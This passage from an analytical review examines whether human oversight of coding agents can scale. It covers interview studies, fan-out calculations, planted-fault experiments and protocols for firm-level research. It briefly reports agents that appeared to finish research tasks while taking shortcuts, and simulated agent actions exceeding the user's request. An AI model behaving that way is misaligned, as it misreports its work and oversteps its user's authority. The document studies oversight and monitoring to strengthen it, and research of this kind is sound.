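However, returning participants will have had another year of practice. Among the agent users surveyed by Ververs and colleagues, 68% agreed that they let AI tools do more of their work as they gain experience with them. Returning participants might therefore delegate more in the second interview even if the tools had not changed. To separate the effect of practice from that of changes in the tools, researchers could add newcomers with about as much experience as the original group had at first, much as METR mixed returning and new developers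 in its second trial. If the newcomers also delegate more than the original group did in its first interviews, experience with agents is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

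## Using these studies in arguments about how far oversight will scale

Human oversight scales if people can keep catching serious errors as agents take on more work, longer tasks and new fields, without the number of supervisors growing as fast as the work. Nobody can observe yet whether this will happen. Studies of coding agent users describe how people supervise today's or last year's agents. Writers on both sides of the question cite these studies or make claims that need such evidence.

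### Who argues what

The hopeful argument is that professionals keep control of the agents they use, so oversight can grow along with use. Huang and colleagues wrote that professional developers control agents and do not vibe code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2026, compares the software engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the heavy lifting. It claims that most software engineers remain in control of their agents, and that a similar pattern seems to apply to most knowledge work.

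The essay reports that Simon Willison, a prominent developer, is mentally exhausted by 11am from supervising agents. This is good evidence that one expert supervises closely, but it is also a reason to doubt that he could supervise twice as many agents.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite Huang and colleagues for the claim that experienced developers control agents through prompts, plan approval and validation. They use the claim modestly, suggesting that when nobody can read all the code, assurance may have to come from something other than reading it, as it did when compilers took over writing machine instructions and programmers turned to test suites and proofs.

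The argument for doubting that oversight will scale is that skilled users already rely on shortcuts, so human oversight cannot keep up. Dhanorkar and colleagues write that ideals of continuous control "often prove unscalable", and one of their participants, P05, said that critiquing every step an agent takes is "not scalable if I have to move fast". Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, states flatly that "Human review does not scale" and expects reviews of agent-written code to become rubber stamps. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the narrower claim that *uniform* oversight does not scale, because reviewing everything at the usual speed uses up the time that agents save. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the mental capacities that oversight requires.

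Similar doubts appear in policy. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the human in the loop is a shallow picture of oversight, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. The preprint *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that the EU AI Act's conception of oversight rests on problematic assumptions about human judgment. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the International AI Safety Report, said that "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The safety report warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

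The evidence behind the doubtful argument is narrower than this list suggests. Samir Passi is an author of three of these works, including the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the three are not independent. Monperrus presents no new data, and he supports his claim about rubber stamps by citing a study of ordinary code review at Microsoft from before coding agents existed.

The doubters also disagree about remedies. Monperrus wants agents to review most code, with people reserved for high-risk changes, unusual designs and cases where the law requires a named person. Passi and Singh argue that human oversight will always be necessary and want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the burden. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not merely the presence of a reviewer. The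 finding that experts take shortcuts does not support any one of these remedies over the others.

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about what counts as oversight. After deciding that he could not critique every step, P05 moved to what he called spec-driven development, in which he settles the requirements, the technical design and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. He wanted tasks that the model "can blindly follow". His account fits both an optimist's view that he had found a form of control that scales and a pessimist's view that he had stopped watching.

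### Five premises of the hopeful argument

To get from "professionals control their agents" to "human oversight will scale", one has to accept the following:

1. Some developers supervise agents closely.
2. Most developers do.
3. Close supervision catches the errors that matter.
4. It still does when tasks are longer and each person runs more agents.
5. It also works outside software.

Since "most" implies "some", the argument depends on four claims. If someone gives the first an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Good evidence for one claim therefore supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

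**Some developers supervise closely.** This is well supported, since Huang and colleagues watched developers do it. Ferris and Bonilla describe a different kind of close control. The operator they studied had no formal training in software engineering and could not review the code her agents wrote for a healthcare platform. But she kept production data out of the agents' reach, tested each change on a private copy of the system, and approved everything that went live.

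The evidence that most developers stay in control of what their coding agents produce is weak, because the samples were small and not random. AI as Normal Technology describes engineers as remaining "in control and accountable for the output", which makes the claim look safer than it is by joining two different things. A developer is accountable for a change that goes out under her name even if she hasn't read it. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

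The same essay treats viral stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such poor supervision is unusual. But the stories may spread because the disasters are unusual. If developers supervised 30% of their sessions badly, and one in 100,000 of those sessions ended with a deleted database, each deletion would still make the news even though poor supervision was common. To its credit, the essay calls the lack of data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

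Interviews cannot establish whether supervision catches the errors that matter, because people cannot report errors they missed. The best test so far concerns permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

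Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added very little to what the classifier caught.

These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing permission prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects. The experiment is also weak evidence of how well people review plans or finished code. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests they give plans more thought. But a developer can reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

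The case that Ferris and Bonilla studied is a useful warning about errors in the software itself. Several of the operator's monitors confirmed that backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 out of 100 checks passed and the other ten never ran, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

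Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and, where they could, compared her account with project records covering six months. Without the records, they would have had to rely on her memory of which checks had failed. But the records contain only the failures that somebody eventually noticed. The study covers one person and one platform, which is enough to refute the claim that a set of checks must be working if it looks complete.

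Experienced users are not sure they catch what matters either. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting how much freedom an agent has, surveyed 21 of them. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns, and 12 named coming to understand the code less well.

There is hardly any evidence that users stay in control when tasks are longer and there are more agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants mostly delegated small tasks, so whatever control they had was under favourable conditions.

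The limited evidence on code volume is discouraging for anyone who equates oversight with reading code. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to committing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. If a reviewer could read 400 lines an hour, reading that much code would take 25 to 50 hours a week. AI as Normal Technology cites a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, and interprets this as a sign that people still control what is released. But if all the extra code went into releases, each one would contain about six times as many lines to check, though much of that code probably never gets released.

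Supervisors' skills may also decline over time. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when participants had to extend the work without the agent. This supports part of what Mitchell and colleagues fear, but a single later task doesn't show that skills decline over years.

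The studies of developers provide no direct evidence that oversight works outside software, and there are reasons to expect it to be harder in other fields. Developers can run tests, compare versions and undo most edits. Dhanorkar and colleagues also chose software engineers as the professionals most likely to understand the technology's limits.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference. A programmer can sometimes accept working code without caring how the agent produced it, but a biologist needs to know how the agent reached a result as well as whether it looks right, because the method is part of what makes a finding credible.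 The team was looking for failures, so we cannot tell from its experience how often they occur in everyday research. Other professions may also have advantages that software lacks, such as a slower pace or stricter rules about who signs off.

### If experts skip checks, will others?

The argument for doubting that oversight will scale also depends on an untested assumption. The finding that some experienced developers take shortcuts is well supported, but the argument requires that everyone else will do the same or worse. This is plausible if checking is seen as a skill, since experts should be best at it, but it fails if expertise itself leads people to delegate more.

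An experienced user may skip a check because she knows what the agent usually gets right. One participant, P13, told Dhanorkar and colleagues that knowing what an agent gets wrong, and what it gets right almost every time, helped him guide it. A programmer whose 2025 writings Ververs and colleagues collected said that familiarity also helps in recognising when a task is making no progress. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve more and interrupt more often, which fits this explanation.

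Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, ten of which contain a serious error. An expert reads only the 40 changes she considers risky. They include eight of the errors, and she recognises six. A beginner reads 70 changes chosen roughly at random, which contain about seven errors, and he recognises half of them. The expert skips twice as many changes as the beginner and still catches more errors. If the beginner also read only 40, still chosen at random, he would catch about two.

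So the expert's habits don't predict that beginners will skip checks, but they might do harm if beginners imitate them. It is reasonable to infer that others will take an expert's shortcut when the reason for it applies to them too. Lack of time affects everyone, and unfamiliarity probably affects beginners more. P11 finds it easier to look at test results than to go through the code, and a beginner has at least as much reason to feel that way. The inference isn't reasonable for shortcuts based on knowing the agent well.

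The small tasks in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study weaken arguments that oversight won't scale as well as arguments that it will. Developers who skip checks on small, easily reviewed tasks may still check large ones. A small task usually puts less at risk, so skipping the check may have been sensible. P01 lets the agent run wild on prototypes, but we don't know what she would do with a two-day change to a payment system.

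Even if everyone took the same shortcuts, oversight would not necessarily have failed. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations and invite debate about which are worth embracing and which are too risky. Their sentence about scaling concerns the ideal of *continuous* human control, so quoting it to show that no form of human oversight can scale goes well beyond what they claimed.

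### Why admissions weigh more than assurances

People who argue that oversight will scale rely heavily on developers who say they check everything, while those who doubt it rely on developers who say they don't. The second group's statements deserve more weight. If careless developers would also claim to be careful, the claim is weak evidence that a developer is careful.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 90 of 100 careful reviewers and 70 of 100 careless ones claim to review everything, while the rest admit to skipping some of it. Of the 160 people who make the claim, 90 are careful, so hearing it should raise our belief that a reviewer is careful only from 50% to 56%. Of the 40 who admit to skipping, 30 are careless, so an admission should raise our belief that a reviewer is careless from 50% to 75%.

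In a company that celebrates delegation, an admission is much weaker evidence of carelessness. If 30% of careful reviewers and 40% of careless ones say they skip things, an admission raises the probability of carelessness only from 50% to 57%. The result also depends on how common carelessness is to begin with. With the original rates, if only one reviewer in five is careless, an admission raises the probability of carelessness to just 43%, so the reviewer is still more likely to be careful.

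We can also learn a good deal about one person from an admission, yet learn little about a group from a few admissions. Under the original rates, a tenth of careful reviewers admit to skipping, so interviews with 17 careful people would produce about two admissions on average. Interviews with 17 people drawn at random from a population in which half are careful would produce three or four. Exactly two admissions would be more likely from the careful group (28%) than from the mixed one (19%), so a paper that quotes two admissions could be describing 17 careful people. Five admissions would be nearly eight times as likely to come from the mixed group as from the careful one.

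Dhanorkar and colleagues identify five participants who relied on the agent's plan instead of its actual work, which is the kind of count we would want. But relying on a plan is not always careless, and the 10% and 30% figures are made up. Finding real rates would require comparing what people say with how they review.

Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they skip or give up on the reasoning an agent displays because it is too long or takes too much time. One said that following it too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. These admissions are believable, but a person who ignores an agent's commentary may still read every line of the code. The admissions are therefore better evidence against relying on displayed reasoning as a safeguard than evidence that the people who skip it review carelessly.

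### How many agents can one person supervise?

Neither argument gets far without some idea of how much human attention an agent needs. Research on operators who control several robots offers a simple measure, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out: the number of machines that one person can supervise. If an agent can run alone for *t* minutes and then needs *a* minutes of attention, then

fan-out = *t* / *a* + 1.

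While one agent runs alone, the supervisor can attend to *t*/*a* others, and the extra 1 is the agent already running. An agent that runs for ten minutes and needs five minutes of attention gives a fan-out of 3. If agents improve until they run for an hour but need half an hour of attention, the fan-out is still 3. It rises to 13 only if the hour of work still needs just five minutes of attention.

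| Time running alone | Attention needed | Fan-out | How attention has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 | Starting point |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 | Not at all |
| 60 minutes | about 12 minutes | about 6 | With the square root of the running time |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 | In proportion to the running time |
| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 2.3 | Faster than the running time |

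We cannot tell from longer runs alone whether oversight will scale. The attention reviewers need to give might grow slowly with running time if they mostly check a result that is no harder to judge after an hour-long run than after a ten-minute one. It might grow faster than running time if early mistakes affect everything built on them.

Fan-out also depends on when people want check-ins. In the survey for *Hedwig*, 11 of the 21 developers preferred them at key milestones. If an hour of work has six times as many milestones as ten minutes of work, and each takes equally long to check, the attention required grows in proportion to the length of the work and fan-out stays the same.

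Switching between agents also takes time. If a supervisor needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing before giving it five minutes of useful attention, the fan-out for hour-long runs falls from 13 to 7.

Some developers already run many agents at once. In one of the 2025 accounts that Ververs and colleagues collected, a developer describes working on three to eight projects at the same time and saving bigger tasks for moments of distraction. While writing the account, the developer was running four refactors (reorganisations of existing code) of one to two hours each. If four agents were the most this person could supervise, the formula implies that each run needed 20 to 40 minutes of attention. The actual figure was probably lower, because the developer was also writing.

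Fan-out is a weak basis for judging oversight because the formula requires the attention an agent *needs*, and outsiders can usually see only how much it gets. A developer who skims each hour-long run for 30 seconds has an apparent fan-out of 121. Shortcuts raise this figure whether or not they let errors through. Another passage in the same collection recommends running three to eight agents in parallel because it "gets stuff done the fastest", which is a measure of output.

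Better tools could reduce the attention that agents actually need. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for coordinating several coding agents, which its designers based on interviews with 14 people and tested in a controlled study with 16. Participants completed more tickets (units of assigned work), ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. They knew when an agent needed attention, but not always how to steer it. Some also felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking, so participants may have spent less effort partly because they understood the code less.

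Developers may not limit the number of agents to what they can supervise, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked about 12 problems with agents and ten demands of supervising them. For 11 of the 12 problems, developers who encountered the problem more often were less inclined to think agents were worth their cost. The same was true of only one of the ten supervision demands. These are correlations, and respondents weren't asked how many agents they would run. But if the demands of supervision do little to deter developers, they could easily run more agents than they can properly check.

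Developers can also raise fan-out by handing supervision to other agents, and Park and colleagues found developers on Reddit doing this. Ferris and Bonilla's operator did it too, and then had to judge what each reviewing agent had examined and how much she could conclude from its verdict. The agents that reviewed the code before release belonged to the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have had the same blind spots. She probably gave each change less attention, but some of her attention shifted to checking the reviewing agents.

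Interviews do not measure how attention grows with the length of a run. Nobody timed how long Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants spent checking each of their small tasks, or how long they should have spent. Even accurate timings would give only the first row of the table, and the hopeful and doubtful arguments differ on which of the other rows comes next.

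## How to design a study that supports a stronger claim

A firm that uses coding agents could fill many of these gaps. It knows which employees have a licence, its logs show how long a change stayed open before someone accepted it, and it can give reviewers code whose faults it already knows. Each improvement takes time, money or cooperation, so anyone planning a study has to decide which claims are worth strengthening.

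### Recruiting from a list

A researcher can invite people at random from a list of everyone the claim is about, such as a firm's developers, instead of asking contacts for volunteers. The researcher then knows how many people refused and, if the firm keeps usage logs, whether those who refused use agents more or less than those who accepted. The employer has to agree, and the results cover only one firm. A list of licence holders is easier to get, but it leaves out people who never wanted a licence or gave theirs up.

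Random invitations alone bring in few former users. If 25 of a firm's 200 developers have stopped using agents, a random sample of 24 will contain about three of them. A quota can reserve six of the 24 places for former users and six for reluctant ones. Researchers can identify former users from logs, but reluctant users look the same as other users there, so researchers need to ask a screening question such as "If it were up to you, would you use the agent more, less or about as much as now?"

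Within each quota, the researcher should still invite people at random and send reminders before replacing anyone. Filling the six places with the first six volunteers brings back self-selection and makes it harder to notice, because the finished sample looks balanced.

Quotas also distort overall percentages. Suppose a firm has 150 willing users and 50 reluctant ones, and a researcher interviews 12 of each. If nine of the willing interviewees and three of the reluctant ones read every change, the overall rate among interviewees is 50%. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimate of about 63% for the firm.

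Sergeyuk and colleagues show how to report refusals. They sent 1,231 invitations, which led to 76 clicks, 67 completed surveys and 62 usable ones. They also made sure their five follow-up interviews included people who had stopped using AI.

### Interviews with the log open

The strongest check on self-report is to collect logs and interviews from the same people. The *ParallelPilot* interviewers did part of this by asking developers to share their screens and walk through a real project in which they had run several agents at once. But a developer who chooses the project will probably choose one that went well. A researcher can get the developer to explain ordinary work too by selecting three of last week's sessions at random and adding the longest one.

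The interviewer should ask what the developer checked in a session, write down the answer, and only then open the session log. Suppose she says she read the whole change, but the log shows 400 lines of code open for six seconds. She may have misremembered, or she may have read the code in another program, and the interviewer can ask which. After 20 interviews, the interviewer can use the mismatches to judge roughly how far to trust developers' answers to that question.

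Logs can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had people work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When participants fixed a hidden fault, they had not been typing for an average of 62% of the task, compared with 43% when they missed one. A researcher who measured engagement by keystrokes would have mistaken careful reading for idleness. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes, so the equipment to measure them is probably not worth its cost for this purpose.

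Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. The ratings were a poor guide to which participants were more thorough, but they helped to compare tasks done by the same person. The 16 people who caught one hidden fault and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. Researchers are therefore likely to learn more by asking participants which of two sessions they checked more carefully than by asking how careful they are.

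Linking logs to interviews takes technical work and means participants are no longer anonymous to the researcher. A study can also support a stronger claim if it separates what developers ask an agent to do, what they do themselves and what they can explain, as Qiao and colleagues did.

### Short questions during the working day

Experience sampling, in which participants answer a few short questions during the working day, can also reduce memory errors. Third Bit notes that developers' sense of how productive they were over a day often differs from their hourly reports.

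*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) used a paper diary at the software company SAP. For three working days, 22 employees wrote down when each task began and ended, how demanding it was, how productive they felt and whether they had mainly used AI. They recorded 445 tasks, 120 of them (27%) mainly with AI. Few people could reconstruct that much in an interview. But the 27% doesn't measure how often they would use AI unprompted, because the researchers had encouraged everyone to use it for at least one continuous hour a day.

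Researchers could study oversight by showing users a prompt after randomly chosen changes: "Before you accepted this, did you read all of it, some of it or none of it?" Choosing changes at random works better than choosing moments at random. A random moment is 24 times as likely to fall in a given two-hour session as in a given five-minute one, so long sessions would dominate the answers.

These prompts interrupt people, and someone who expects a question about reading may start to read more. The researcher can measure this effect by sending prompts to a random half of the participants in the first week and comparing the two halves' logs.

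Repeating the prompts every six months can show a trend if the wording and recruitment stay the same. Some participants will leave between waves, and the firm has to keep cooperating. Five fixed questions are easier to keep repeating than an hour-long interview.

### What to report

Good reporting is the easiest improvement, but researchers have to plan for it because nobody can recall settings from months earlier. Salerno and colleagues state that they held their interviews between June and August 2026 and list the tools each participant used. Few studies of coding agents report everything in this table.

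| Item | Where to find it | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork dates | First and last session | To work out how old the findings are |
| Tool version and model | The log of each session | To know which agent people were supervising |
| Permission mode and rules | The settings screen | To know whether a person or a classifier approved actions |
| Task length | Running time and lines changed | To judge whether the findings apply to longer tasks |
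| People invited, refusing and dropping out | Recruitment records, by group | To calculate how much non-response could matter |
| Funding and data access | Contracts | To know who could have influenced or blocked the results |
| Questions and coding rules | Interview guide and codebook, with dates | To separate planned tests from patterns found afterwards |

Researchers can register their rules for categorising data before they collect the main data. *The Prompt Triangle* (2026), a plan for a study of 30 developers, commits its researchers to registering a coding manual with worked examples and rules for ambiguous cases. Fixing the rules early makes it harder to fit categories to a favoured conclusion, but it suits exploratory work less well, where the aim is to find unexpected categories.

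### Planting faults

None of these steps can show which errors developers miss. To find out, a researcher can put known faults into an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six small programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

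Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they checked something beyond the compulsory tests, but they looked into risks specific to the task in only 40, produced evidence of the fault in 35, and recognised it in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30, and two more faults in other ways. This breakdown is more useful than the overall rate, because a reviewer who never tests a refund needs different help from one who sees the wrong balance and doesn't notice the error. For 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix, participants still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

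A test of how well reviewers catch faults also needs correct code, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten AI-written assertions each, half of them wrong. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions but also rejected 26% of the correct ones. Tossing a coin for each assertion would have caught about as many wrong ones, but it would also have rejected about half of the correct ones.

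The same method works for suggestions and permissions. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a code completion tool that occasionally suggested a misleading line, such as one that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request.

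| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | Faults that passed the automated checks | 39% fixed |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 Python programmers | Wrong assertions among correct ones | 49% recognised |
| Hutchison and colleagues | 55 students | Misleading one-line suggestions | Students who more often accepted suggestions with the tab key also accepted more misleading ones (correlation 0.73) |
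| Yan | 113 people without a professional software background | Actions beyond the user's request | People who set rules in advance blocked about 40%; people who approved each action blocked about 60% |

None of these experiments tested professional developers reviewing an agent's changes to a codebase they know. Khojah and colleagues came closer in one respect, by planting faults in the code they showed to 32 practitioners, but they did not score whether anyone found the faults. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have helped them read naturally. Scoring the reviews would have produced detection rates from the same sessions, but it might have made participants read more anxiously.

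A detection rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers choose. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, it ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, a difference their pilot had not shown. Faults taken from a firm's past incidents are more realistic, but they leave out the kinds of fault that nobody there has noticed.

The rate at which people catch faults also depends on how often faults appear. Two-thirds of the tasks in that study began with faulty code, and after the first round the researchers showed participants their results. One participant said this made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The share of hidden faults fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may also have helped. Another participant made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. These effects can raise or lower the rate, so a planted-fault experiment is weak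 evidence of the exact share of faults that people catch at work. It is better for comparing two ways of working, because the same distortions affect both.

### How many decisions are enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new review tool raises detection from 50% to 70%. Two conventions set the sample size. The study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p* is their average, each group needs

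*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent decisions about faulty code, which here comes to about 93. Decisions about correct code are extra. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 388 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, since a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If each person makes *m* decisions and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

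1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If each person makes four decisions and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.6. Each group then needs 149 decisions from 38 people, compared with 93 decisions from 93 people if each person makes only one.

Having everyone work both with and without the tool requires even fewer participants, because each reviewer serves as their own comparison. If the correlation of 0.2 also holds between the two conditions, 38 people in total are enough, each making two decisions with the tool and two without. But people may carry over what they learn. A reviewer who has just found a planted fault may look harder at the next change, so the order of the two conditions should vary between people, and nobody should see their results until the end.

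These formulas treat the faults as interchangeable, but the range from 8% to 75% shows that they are not. Each fault should therefore appear equally often in both conditions, or one condition might look better only because it had the easier faults. The study also needs a good number of different faults, because with only two we would mostly learn about those two.

### Obstacles and partial remedies

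Many firms won't let outsiders see their code. An employee or a contractor bound by the firm's rules can do the qualitative coding on its premises and release only counts and approved quotations. Salerno and colleagues withheld their participants' names, employers and transcripts, which protects people but prevents readers from checking the interpretation. An independent researcher could partly check it by recoding a sample of transcripts on site.

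Screen recordings are even riskier, because they can capture passwords, customer data and messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues recorded only on a study laptop during controlled sessions, so they had no recordings of ordinary work. A compromise is to log times, file counts and approvals but no code or prompts, and to let participants delete sessions before the researcher sees them. The researcher should report how many sessions participants deleted, because they are likely to delete the embarrassing ones first.

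Recruiting from an employee list increases workplace pressure, because a developer may worry that her manager will learn that she refused, or that she approves changes without reading them. Somebody outside her chain of command should send the invitations, and managers should receive only group results. Developers should take part during paid hours. In a firm that rewards heavy AI use, some will still doubt that their responses are kept from managers, and this will affect their answers.

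Planting faults usually involves deception. Hutchison and colleagues did not warn students about the misleading suggestions, because a warning would have defeated the purpose of the study. An ethics board approved this, and students who declined to take part could earn the same credit without the tool. In a firm, the researcher can tell reviewers that some changes contain known faults without saying which or how many. This is more honest, though it probably makes reviewers more alert than usual. Researchers should tell all participants afterwards which faults were planted and let them withdraw their results. They should also keep the faulty code in a separate copy of the project that nobody can release to customers.

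Researchers often depend on vendors for data. Four of the six people who wrote Sergeyuk and colleagues' study worked at JetBrains, whose logs the study used. Few outsiders could have collected two years of data from 800 developers, but a vendor can decide which questions researchers may use its data to study. A firm can rely less on the vendor by exporting its own logs, and outside researchers can ask for a written guarantee that they can publish whatever they find. Hutchison and colleagues avoided the problem by building their own completion tool, which gave them full control of the logs but required students to use an unfamiliar program.

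### A protocol for a firm with 200 developers

A hypothetical firm has 130 willing agent users, 30 reluctant ones, 25 former users and 15 developers who have never used an agent. It wants to know how its developers review agents' changes, and whether they miss more faults when a change is longer. The second question is relevant to one of the premises missing from arguments about scaling. The study leaves out the 15 developers who have never used an agent.

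The researcher invites 43 willing users, 21 reluctant users and eight former users at random. If three-quarters of each group accept, the study has 32 willing, 16 reluctant and six former users. The researcher deliberately overrepresents reluctant users, so weights any estimate for the whole firm.

| Weeks | Step | Participants | Time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Recruit, and test the materials on five other people | 54 recruited | A few minutes |
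| 3–4 | Collect logs and send two prompts a day | 48 current users | About 10 minutes in total |
| 5–6 | Interview with the log open | 12 willing, 6 reluctant and 6 former users | 1 hour |
| 7–8 | Review changes, some with planted faults | 48 current users | About 2.5 hours, in two sittings |

The planted faults come last because they could change how people review their ordinary work. Participants spend about 152 hours in total, or four working weeks for one person. Preparing the changes might easily take just as long.

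For the experiment, two engineers prepare 12 changes based on past incidents. Each change has a short version of about 50 lines and a long one of about 200, and both versions come with and without the same fault. The extra lines in the long version are correct. Every reviewer sees eight different changes, two of each kind: short and faulty, short and correct, long and faulty, long and correct. This gives 96 decisions about faulty code at each length, enough to distinguish a 70% detection rate from a 50% one if reviewers who do well on short changes also tend to do well on long ones. Reviewers may take as long as they like, and the log records their time, so the firm also learns how much longer they spend on the long changes.

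The study could estimate how often the firm's current users say they read a whole change, with bounds to account for people who refused to take part. The interviews could show where developers' accounts disagree with their logs, and why some people gave up on agents. The experiment could show that these reviewers miss the same faults more often when the faults are surrounded by more code.

The study could not show what share of faults the firm catches in everyday work, because the reviewers would know about the test and half the changes would be faulty. Six former users are too few to show which reason for giving up is most common. The results also would not show how developers elsewhere review code, or what happens when an agent runs for a day and changes 5,000 lines. If the experiment found no clear difference between short and long changes, there could still be a difference too small for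 it to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with the same design would take about 156 reviewers, nearly all of the firm's 160 current users.
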